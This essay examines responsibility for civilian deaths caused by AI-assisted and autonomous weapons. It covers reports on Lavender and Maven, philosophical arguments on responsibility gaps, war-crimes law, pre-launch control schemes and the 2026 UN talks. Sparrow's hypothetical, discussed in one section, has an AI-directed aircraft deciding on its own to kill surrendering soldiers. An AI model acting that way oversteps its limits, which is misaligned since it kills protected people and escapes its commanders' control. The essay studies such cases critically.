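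The figure of 20 seconds comes from an April 2024 article about Gaza by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Habsora, mentioned earlier, mainly recommended buildings. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, chiefly to make sure the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

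If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have caught the errors that mattered most. It would remove a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. An error rate of one in ten on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people wrongly identified. In terms of the composition rules, a target needed approval from both the software and the officer, but the officer checked only whether the person was male, so only the software assessed whether the person was a militant.

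The American Maven system reportedly let 20 people do targeting work that had once needed more than 2,000, which shows why armies want such software. The larger staff probably caught some errors because separate people handled the evidence, even though most of them were not there to check one another's conclusions. A smaller staff can still catch such errors only if someone examines the original pictures and intercepts before the attack.

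Language models could shorten the chain further. A language-model agent can search reports, run other programs, compare their results and write a recommendation. It would do work once divided among several people, and the officer would read its summary instead of the evidence. Suppose one intercepted phone call appears in three intelligence reports. The agent, like a careless analyst, might count it as three confirmations, and the three reports would give no more protection against error than three drones with the same software. The officer could discover the mistake only by tracing each report to its source.

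Published research on such agents still consists largely of simulations and proposals, such as the 2025 tests of language models on targeting decisions and the 2026 design for an automated checkpoint. Reports of Maven's speed in the 2026 war against Iran do not establish how much of the work a language model did, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. To interpret the rejection rate, investigators would also need to know how many suggestions were wrong, because an officer may approve 99 of 100 suggestions either because the software is excellent or because the officer has stopped checking.

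## Who is responsible for a killing that several agents brought about

When people and machines together kill a civilian by mistake, investigators may agree on who did what but still disagree about who is responsible. This is partly because "responsible" has several meanings, each with its own conditions.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Who can bear it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
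| Causal | Contributing to the death | People, machines, even fog | An explanation |
| Moral | Having had enough control, and having known of the harm or been able to foresee it | People, and perhaps organisations | Blame, apology, amends |
| Criminal | Committing a forbidden act in the required state of mind | People | Punishment |
| Command | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that one knew of or should have known of | Commanders and some civilian superiors | Punishment |
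| State | A breach of international law by someone whose conduct counts as the state's | States | An end to the breach, and reparation |

A drone that mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher helps to cause the driver's death but is not guilty of anything. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible, although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The debate about such gaps mostly concerns moral and criminal responsibility. Even if no court can convict anyone, the state may still owe the driver's family reparation.

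### How Matthias and Sparrow describe the gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator then answers for the results unless the machine fails to work as described, in which case the maker does.

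Matthias used a vehicle on Mars to show where this fails. In his first case, a technician steers it from Earth with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and in a sandstorm it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In the second case, the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which ground it can cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmers can say that their method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered after landing. Matthias saw a growing number of such cases, in which nobody controls the machine well enough to answer for it. He did not think society could realistically give up such machines.

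Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised a similar problem about war and concluded that armies should not use such machines. He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not made a mistake. It has registered that they want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

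1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for this attack, unless they were negligent.
3. Neither can the commander who sent the aircraft.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. The army may therefore not use the weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify those responsible, and that without prosecutions armies would fight with less restraint. He allows for accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

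The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares holding the programmers responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

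A commander who fires long-range artillery answers for shells that land off target, and armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less its orders determine what it does. He thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choices.

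Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. An army could destroy it or, if it were paid, dock its wages, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine like that would count morally as a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose of keeping people out of danger.

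The argument does not apply to a Harpy or a ship defence gun, since neither weighs reasons for killing prisoners. But Sparrow sees a version of the problem even when a human makes the final decision. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile, it is unclear whether the pilot can still be held responsible for the result. Armies now use AI in ways closer to this example than to that of the aircraft that bombs prisoners.

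### Testing the replies to Sparrow

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use this comparison to argue against his third premise. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give dangerous equipment to anyone who lacks the competence to use it, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller conclude that whoever arms and deploys a half-competent machine is responsible for what it does.

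This argument is convincing if the commander knows that the machine is unreliable. It is less convincing if long testing suggests that the machine is reliable, since lending a car to a licensed driver is not negligent. Even then, the commander launched the weapon despite some risk, and it is fair to demand a justification. Sparrow is right that it would be unjust to convict the commander of murdering prisoners because a machine chose to kill them. But the commander can answer for the launch without being treated as if the machine's choice were the commander's own. How much blame the commander deserves depends on the size of the risk, the efforts made to reduce it and the purpose of the attack.

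Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon through limits set before launch, even if nobody can reach it afterwards. His example is a thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat, which has no information about the colleague, does what its owner set it to do, and the owner is at fault for not thinking of the visitor. Wood calls machines that carry out their user's purpose "will-extending" and contrasts them with "will-offloading" machines, to which the user hands over the decision.

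The thermostat's owner could have remembered the visit. A commander who confines a munition to one stretch of road after checking who uses it is in a similar position, as were the people who reportedly sent a Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whichever object its software picked there. But limits set in advance do less to establish who is responsible when the harm comes from something nobody could have known at launch. If a drone sent to destroy launchers in a valley hits a farm lorry there, it has stayed within the commander's limits but has not done what the commander intended. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith. A commander acting in bad faith could set very wide limits to avoid knowing what the weapon would hit.

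Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness, since a general who volunteers has little reason to object to being held responsible. But the general's promise cannot establish the intent that a criminal court looks for. It may also protect the person who was at fault, such as a programmer who ignored a failed test.

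Sparrow considers only individuals and the machine, but an army or a defence ministry could also be responsible. Organisations make decisions, sometimes ones that none of their members support. Suppose three officers may attack a vehicle only if it is a launcher, the area is clear of civilians and no safer weapon is available. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Is it a launcher? | Is the area clear? | Is this the safest weapon? | Verdict |
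|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | Do not attack |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | Do not attack |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | Do not attack |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attack |

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this a discursive dilemma. All three officers would refuse, but their procedure produces an attack. It seems fair to blame the organisation, because it adopted the procedure and can change it. The organisation can also explain the death to the family, apologise and pay compensation. Sparrow's first premise requires much of this.

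An organisation cannot go to prison, however, and the taxpayers who fund the compensation had no part in the attack. Blaming the organisation can also shield the people in it. Someone chose the voting procedure, and any of the three officers could have pointed out the absurd result. It is therefore best for investigators to look for individual faults first and assign collective responsibility only for whatever remains.

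Another response is to reject the first premise and tolerate some gaps. Simpson and Müller compare weapons with bridges. An engineer builds a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. An official inspects it, and drivers are expected to keep to the weight limit. If a 7-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger one would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

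A single failure sometimes reveals little about reliability. Simpson and Müller give the example of an anti-malarial drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. A weapon with the same limit for wrongful strikes would probably be failing to meet it if 10 of 2,000 attacks were wrongful, though no single strike would prove this. An army therefore cannot claim that its weapons stay within such a limit unless it records what they hit.

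A family in enemy territory gains nothing from the drone overhead, unlike people who cross a bridge, and never agreed to its error rate. Simpson and Müller accept that the risk must be fair to those who bear it, and think some autonomous weapons will meet this condition. They also separate responsibility from blame, since a company that sells a drug remains responsible for hallucinations it causes even when nobody is to blame for them. This suggests a weaker first premise that is easier to defend, namely that someone must answer for every death, with an explanation and sometimes compensation, even if nobody is to blame for it.

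Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that widely accepted weapons are no different. An artillery crew firing at a map reference, for example, knows nothing about the individuals it may kill. This is a fair objection to singling out new weapons, but it may also be a reason to think less of the old ones.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the fourth premise, on whether a machine can properly be punished. An army can withdraw or destroy a dangerous model, but with present machines that is a kind of repair, and it does not give a victim's family an offender who understands the killing.

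### Many hands, unforeseen interactions and the nearest human

Sparrow's case involves one machine and one commander. With several agents, a gap in responsibility can arise even if every machine is simple. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to determine who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands.

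Suppose three officers approve an attack that needs only two approvals. Each can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing, because the other two approvals were enough. If people were responsible only when their own choice made the difference, nobody would be responsible for the attack. It is better to judge each person by whether their act was part of a set of acts that together caused the death, and by what they knew at the time.

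When an officer orders an attack that software recommended, the officer can blame the recommendation, and the developer can reply that the officer made the final decision. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that it may be hard to apportion responsibility for decisions that a human and a machine made jointly.

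Interaction also makes harm harder to foresee. Suppose a scout drone's software gives an object a score of 0.8 to mean "worth a second look", while the ranking software treats anything above 0.75 as confirmed. Each program passes its own tests, but together they treat an object that needs a second look as confirmed. Four programs that can each be in ten relevant states have 10,000 combined states, and a fifth raises this to 100,000, so testers cannot try them all. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 SIPRI report by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, cites the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will eventually have accidents.

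But someone can foresee a kind of accident without being able to predict a particular one. A person who stores petrol beside a stove can foresee a fire without knowing which spark will start it. Whoever connects the programs should therefore check how each one will interpret the others' messages, and an army that gives nobody this job has itself created the accountability gap. Filler goes further in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, attributing any such gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. That is true of many gaps, but even a careful army cannot rule out every harmful combination.

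Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator nearest to an accident a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator who had little control may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Operators are easy to blame because theirs is often the last human action in the log. After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, for example, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer, although the system had treated an order to get ready as permission to fire.

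Filler warns of operators who are liable but have no practical way to intervene, while their superiors plead that they lacked knowledge or control. A formal veto adds to this danger if the operator has no real chance to use it. Commanders who allow 20 seconds for each recommendation bear more responsibility than an operator who fails to investigate every one. But an operator who ignores a clear warning, or approves a strike without looking when there was time to, is also at fault for misusing the control he or she had.

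### What a criminal court would have to prove

According to Bo and colleagues, a war crime of unlawful attack typically has four elements:

- conduct by one or more human beings, since current law does not hold machines criminally responsible;
- a serious violation, such as making civilians the object of an attack;
- the required state of mind;
- a recognised form of involvement, such as committing, ordering or assisting the crime.

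The required state of mind is likely to be the main obstacle. Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to have acted "wilfully", and the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, says "intentionally". Someone who aims at civilians has intent, someone who knowingly takes a serious, unjustified risk of harming them is reckless, and someone who overlooks a risk that a careful person would have noticed is negligent. Negligence alone is normally not enough for a war crime.

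Legal sources differ on whether recklessness is enough to make someone criminally responsible for a killing. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires people to mean to cause a consequence or to be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) describes it as an open question whether recklessness or a failure to act is enough. The question matters because people who use autonomous weapons are more likely to accept too much risk to civilians than to aim at them.

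The two treaties also differ on whether an unlawful attack must cause harm to be a war crime. Under the protocol, it must kill or injure civilians, so a prosecutor has to link the attack to the harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software picked the target. Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if it hurts no one.

Suppose an operator sees a drone heading for a bus and does not press the abort button. The protocol obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. A commander who fails to verify a target breaches the duty to take precautions. That breach is not itself a war crime, but it may help prove that the commander meant to hit civilians.

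Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their human subordinates. A drone has no criminal intent, so it cannot commit a crime, and its commander cannot punish it. If everyone involved acted in good faith, there is no underlying crime. The doctrine still applies if a subordinate deliberately sends a drone to attack civilians and the commander knew or should have known but did nothing. A commander who orders such an attack is directly guilty. To cover a commander who merely tolerates a dangerous machine, states would have to drop the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime, which would in effect create a new offence of reckless deployment.

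Armed forces also use the phrase in a broader sense. In Filler's example, a US Navy captain is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision, and she loses her command because she answers for the ship. People can be held responsible in this sense even if no court would convict them. Less proof is needed because they lose a post rather than their liberty, but the family of someone killed may think that a small penalty for a death.

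### What the state answers for

The SIPRI report describes state responsibility as covering breaches of any binding rule of humanitarian law, including failures long before an attack. A party to Additional Protocol I that skips the required weapons review has broken the law even if the weapon works well. So has a state that fails to train its forces in the law of war or give them legal advisers. The rules on state responsibility do not themselves require anyone to have been at fault, though the particular obligation may. This makes state responsibility well suited to an attack involving several people, because investigators can consider the conduct of the analyst, the officer and the operator together.

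A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A state that buys a company's drone without properly reviewing it is responsible for that failure. A state that supplies weapons to another state knowing that the recipient will use them unlawfully may also be in breach.

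Governments disagree about responsibility for malfunctions. The United States has argued that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment failure does not in itself violate the law. Switzerland has argued that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction is the cause. Much depends on how careful the attacker had to be. Some lawyers would judge this by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, but that standard is also disputed. The American position is plausible for a fault that no feasible test could have revealed, but it would be too lenient if it also excused faults that the state could have found.

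State responsibility is hard to enforce. States seldom pursue another state for a missed review unless it contributed to an injury, and they do not have to publish their reviews. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opaque AI and blurred command responsibility leave victims without a remedy through the traditional routes of criminal liability. The state's duties remain, but a family without access to the evidence may never benefit from them. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* points out that state and individual responsibility operate side by side. A state must still make reparation after one of its officers is convicted, and paying it does not excuse the officer's crime.

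### A pickup on a farm road

In an invented case, an army expects 20 rocket launchers and about 200 other vehicles in a farming district behind enemy lines, and its intelligence staff believe that most civilians have left. The commander authorises attacks on launchers for six hours. A scout drone labels a pickup loaded with irrigation pipes as a launcher. Software ranks it first, and a coordinating drone assigns it to the nearest striker, an armed drone that dives on its target. The operator sees a red symbol and a score, has 20 seconds to veto the attack, and lets it proceed.

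The scout then sends a clearer picture, which shows the pipes and two people in the cab. The operator presses abort, but jamming has already cut the striker's link. The commander expected jamming and approved a setting that makes the striker continue without a link. The striker hits the pickup and kills a farmer and his daughter.

In tests, the system recognised 95 per cent of launchers and mistook 0.5 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. The commander could therefore expect about 19 correct detections and one false alarm.

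| Person | What they knew | What they could foresee | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The test results | Occasional false alarms | Nothing on the day, but earlier could have made the striker break off whenever it lost its link |
| Reviewer | The results for each machine, and the plan to connect them | That a wrong label could pass from one machine to the next | Approval of the system, or its use before a joint test |
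| Commander | The error rate and the likelihood of jamming | About one wrongful attack in 20, with no way to recall it | The operation, or the setting to continue without a link |
| Operator | The symbol and the score | That the label might be wrong | The attack, but only during the 20 seconds |

Probably nobody here committed a war crime, because nobody aimed at civilians or recognised them in time to save them. The operator could easily take the blame for the system's failure, since the log shows a missed veto and a late abort. But the symbol and the score gave the operator no particular reason to object. The commander bears the most responsibility, because he or she knew the error rate and still let the striker continue without a link. That decision may have been reasonable if the launchers were about to fire on a town, but much less so if they were parked. The reviewer is at fault if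 a joint test was feasible and he or she did not insist on one. The state probably breached its duty to take precautions if the scout could have taken the clearer picture before the attack without letting a real launcher escape.

Now suppose that the developer's tests had revealed a defect. The software mistakes 30 per cent of pickups carrying pipes for launchers, and 40 of the district's 200 other vehicles are such pickups. The expected number of false alarms rises from one to about 13 (40 × 0.30 + 160 × 0.005), and about 40 per cent of all alarms are false. Responsibility then depends on who knew:

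- If the developer hid the defect, the reviewer and the commander relied on false figures, and most of the blame is the developer's. There may still be no war crime to charge. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime must do so for the purpose of facilitating it, and here nobody else committed one. Prosecutors might have to turn to national law on fraud or manslaughter.
- If the reviewer knew and approved the system without restricting its use, he or she shares the blame. The state can then hardly call the death an unforeseeable malfunction.
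- If the commander knew, he or she was reckless. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten attacks hits the wrong vehicle is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.6¹⁰). A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that the commander meant every attack for a launcher and did not know which ones would go wrong. Current law does not clearly settle this.
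- If the operator knew, 20 seconds may have been enough to ask for another picture. If nobody passed on the warning, the operator is no more to blame than before. Boulanin and Bo want states to draw up a "scheme of responsibility" setting out who must do what and when, which would show whose job it was to pass the warning on.

In another version, the software has no such defect, but an enemy agent has hidden a transmitter among the pipes. The transmitter imitates a launcher's radio signals, so the scout's camera and radio receiver seem to confirm each other. If the agent wanted the army to kill the family, perhaps to film the result, the agent chose the victims and bears the most blame, even though the army's weapon killed them.

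The agent's guilt does not clear everyone else. Deception is common in war, and people who plan attacks must allow for it. If intelligence staff had reported the same trick a week earlier and the commander changed nothing, the commander took a known risk. The developer may also be at fault if the software gave full weight to a signal that anyone could imitate. But if the trick was new and no feasible check would have exposed it, the attackers may have done all that the law requires, and their state may not have broken it.

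Boulanin and Bo want to require that autonomous weapons be traceable, so that investigators can link what a weapon did to the people who developed and used it. In this case the drones' logs would accurately record a launcher's signal, which would make the attack look justified, but they would not show who sent the signal. Unless someone finds the transmitter in the wreckage, the family may never learn that an enemy agent was responsible.

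## How decisions made before launch can fix responsibility

The most important decision in the pickup case came before any drone took off, when the commander allowed the striker to continue without a link. Several writers want armies and investigators to focus on such decisions. Jamming and short deadlines may stop a person from approving each attack, but before launch there is usually time to read the test results, ask questions and record who answered them. The moral case rests on Wood's argument that people can control a weapon through limits set in advance. The practical proposals differ mainly in what the commander would sign.

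### Directives, weights and maps

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" modeled on the advance care directive in medicine. An advance care directive states which treatments a patient wants or refuses, and doctors follow it if the patient can no longer decide. An advance control directive would state what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast or too slowly for people to follow, or when too many machines act at once.

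Under Devitt's proposal, the people who sign a directive for an autonomous system would first have to learn how the system behaves, through trials, exercises and simulations that run at a human pace. A simulator would slow down an automatic cyber defence so that officers could work through each decision, and speed up an underwater drone's long voyage so that they stayed alert. Devitt treats the signed directive as a contract, so after an incident lawyers could compare what the system did with what the contract allowed. She leaves the directive's legal form and actual limits to others, and accepts that nobody yet knows whether such systems are predictable enough.

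The medical comparison shows that a decision can remain someone's own even if it takes effect later. But a military directive needs an outside check that a medical one does not, because a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers who have not agreed to them, while a patient accepts risks to his or her own body.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that the commander assign a weight to each item on a law-of-war checklist, according to Michael Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute. The machine would then look for the action with the best total. A log would preserve the weights so that "the commander who set the weights" could be held accountable.

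But few people can tell from a weight what a machine will do. In the earlier ship example, changing one penalty was enough to make a doubtful alarm trigger an attack. A commander who signs for the weights should therefore also see the resulting attack threshold and the expected number of wrongful attacks. The legal requirement to distinguish civilians from military targets would still need a fixed rule outside the calculation.

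Carey proposes that commanders choose a program and a map. The program contains all the orders the system has before the moment of attack, which specify the kinds of target it may engage, under which rules and how independently. Aegis commanders already choose among sets of instructions for different threats instead of approving every interception. This suits a slow ship with a large crew. But a drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing its program mid-flight. A program strict enough for the village would waste most of the benefit of autonomy everywhere else.

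Staff divide the area into cells on a map, and the commander gives each cell a risk classification and a ceiling on autonomy that expires at a set time. Each system has a certified rating for each program, and it may act only as independently as both the ceiling and the rating allow. The drone stores the boundaries and times before launch, so it can change its behaviour at a line on the map without a radio link. When a ceiling expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode. Armies already use similar measures, such as no-fire areas and kill boxes, which are blocks of the battlefield that commanders open to attack for a set period.

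In an essay for the Lieber Institute on groups of drones, Burak Oktenli wants the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to examine the composition rule, so that the reviewer can say before launch where a person's judgement enters in each mode. Article 36 gives him some support because it covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. He also asks for tamper-evident records, which reveal any later alteration. They should show when the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its conclusion, the evidence behind that conclusion, when each step happened and whether the conclusion fluctuated. An unaltered record can still contain false data, so Oktenli makes the integrity of the inputs a separate duty.

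### One drone over three cells

Suppose a drone hunts rocket launchers along a route that crosses farmland behind enemy lines, a village and the area around a hospital. Its certificate allows it to attack launchers by itself in open country, but in built-up areas it may attack only targets a person has approved.

| Cell | Ceiling | What the drone may do | A possible error | The first record to examine |
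|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty enemy ground | Full autonomy against launchers, 14:00 to 14:30 | Find, select and attack a launcher | It hits a farm lorry carrying pipes | The tests behind the certificate, then the evidence that the cell was empty |
| Village | A person approves each attack | Search, send pictures and wait | It hits a launcher beside an occupied house | The approval: what the operator saw and how long he or she had |
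| Hospital area | No attacks | Fly and film | It attacks an ambulance | The position log, then the tests of the software that enforces boundaries |

If jamming cuts the link over the village, the drone can go on searching but cannot attack. The commander has thus decided in advance what the drone may do in each place if it loses the link.

The ceiling on autonomy around the hospital is stricter than the one Carey proposes, which would let a machine with a high enough rating choose targets there by itself. That seems a mistake. A hospital loses its protection only if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, and normally only after a warning has been ignored. A high rating for recognising vehicles is very little evidence that a machine can judge whether either condition has been met.

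After an error, Carey would have investigators ask whether staff classified the cell correctly, whether the system was certified honestly and whether the commander's designation suited the operation. Each question leads to a named person and a dated document. In the farmland case, the commander may reasonably answer that the certificate was sound and that a patrol had found the area empty an hour earlier. The tester may not have a good answer if the trials included no lorries carrying pipes.

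These documents would not by themselves make a mistake a war crime, but they would help establish what each person knew. They could also shift blame onto a junior officer who drew a boundary under orders and had no authority to delay the attack. The record should therefore include objections and who overruled them.

### Moving civilians, drift, false data and weak certificates

The map shows the ground as it was when someone drew it. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the "empty" cell at random, on average one every four hours. If the commander opens the cell for six hours, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one vehicle arrives (1 − e^−1.5). If the commander opens it for half an hour, the chance is 12 per cent.

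Shorter windows, however, require more of officers' time. Covering an area of 100 cells for six hours takes 1,200 half-hour designations. At five minutes each, they would keep about 17 officers busy for the full six hours, while a single set of six-hour designations would take one officer a little over eight hours. Carey expects software to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps. But an officer could end up approving those maps after a glance, much as officers now approve targets. The scheme would then have moved the hurried approval to an earlier stage, where one mistake can affect every attack in a cell.

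Navigation errors can put the drone in the wrong cell. Without outside signals, it estimates its position from its own movement, and the estimate drifts. If the error grows by 20 metres a minute, the drone may be 500 metres off after 25 minutes, so it could attack in the village while its log places it over farmland. Carey replies that engineers can measure drift and withhold a certificate when the uncertainty exceeds a cell's limit. In this example, barring the drone from attacking alone within 300 metres of the village would protect the village for 15 minutes. The remedy fails if the enemy transmits false satellite signals that the drone accepts, because the drone may then report a wrong position with a low estimate of its error.

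False information can also enter through the people who draw the map. Oktenli quotes Richard Moyes, who leads the campaign group Article 36, warning that human decisions stop being meaningful when nobody knows the source or age of the information behind them. Each classification should therefore list its sources and their age. If the only evidence that a cell was empty was a three-day-old survey, the commander who opened the cell took a known risk. If the enemy had planted false reports, investigators would need evidence from outside the system, such as witnesses or commercial satellite images.

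The certificate is the hardest part for a commander to check. Suppose a system must make 100 test attacks without hitting anything harmless. A system that goes wrong 3 per cent of the time would still pass about once in 20 trials (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, an army would need about 3,000 test attacks without a mistake, in scenes as difficult as those of the war. Manufacturers and armies in a hurry have reason to count easy scenes towards that total. Carey concedes that a rating guarantees nothing, but his scheme depends on it more than his short discussion suggests. Testers independent of both buyer and seller would help, as would cancelling the rating whenever the software changes.

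Decisions made in advance are most useful where the target is a military object, the time window is short and few people live nearby. A commander cannot know in advance whether a particular soldier will have just surrendered when the weapon attacks. For attacks on people, the commander would therefore need either a live link to the weapon or a limit that forbids the attack.

### What American policy requires before launch

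The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, already contains parts of these proposals. Most of its duties fall on the people who develop and field a weapon:

- Senior civilian and military officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.
- Lawyers carry out a preliminary review for the first decision and a full one for the second.
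- Developers must check the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- They must test again after changes, to find out whether an update has damaged a safety feature.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Some weapons don't need senior approval, including human-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

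The tests serve much of the purpose of Carey's certificate. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request input when it cannot stay within its commander's limits on time and area, a rule that resembles his expiring cells. But it does not require a commander to record why autonomy was acceptable in each cell. An investigator might find excellent test reports but no record of why someone believed the road was clear of civilians.

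The 2023 text is also a provisional guide, because the June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for an update and that period ended in September. The revised targeting doctrine gives AI a larger role, so the update may well loosen some of these duties. Faster reviews could weaken them too. Ten days may be enough for lawyers to examine a familiar type of counter-drone gun, but it is very little time to examine a network of machines that divide targets among themselves.

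### Britain's two answers

In 2026 the British armed forces minister gave two answers to the question of whether a person must always choose the target. According to Carey, the minister argued that there "must be a human in the loop", but also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Carey calls this a contradiction. The statements could be compatible if the first is the normal rule and the second an exception, for instance for missile defence. But the rule then gives little assurance until the government says who may order the exception and against which targets.

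The defence ministry's 2022 policy opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase, too, can cover a limit set before launch as well as a person's approval of each attack.

Campaigners want Britain to commit itself. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticises Britain for not joining a statement supporting negotiations on the draft UN rules, although it keeps saying that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the right place for them. According to a United Nations transcript, the British delegation at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and did not call for binding rules. Britain may want rules of some kind, but its statement does not rule out the minister's exception.

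### The elements agreed in September 2026

The UN expert group's mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument", in effect the raw material for a possible treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for the preparatory meeting, according to the same transcript from the United Nations. The agreed elements contain:

- a description of the weapons they cover;
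- a statement that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had references to design and development removed from the text in its last week, along with references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had asked states in August to keep the last four. The removals matter for decisions made before launch because a certificate is supposed to establish predictability and reliability, a log is supposed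 to make an attack traceable, and engineers choose a swarm's composition rule during design.

A paragraph on manufacturing was also deleted. In the transcript of 3 September, published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands.

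Delegations also disagreed over whether "judgment" or "control" should come first. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean account by a campaigner who attended, describes how "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply by fitting a machine with safety devices. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the original order, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the new one, which prevailed.

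Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence, which says that "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". It also requires people to determine the measures needed to comply with the law and put them into practice. The campaigner gives narrower operating zones and times as examples. This requirement is close to Carey's map, and it probably matters more than the word order because it specifies something people have to do.

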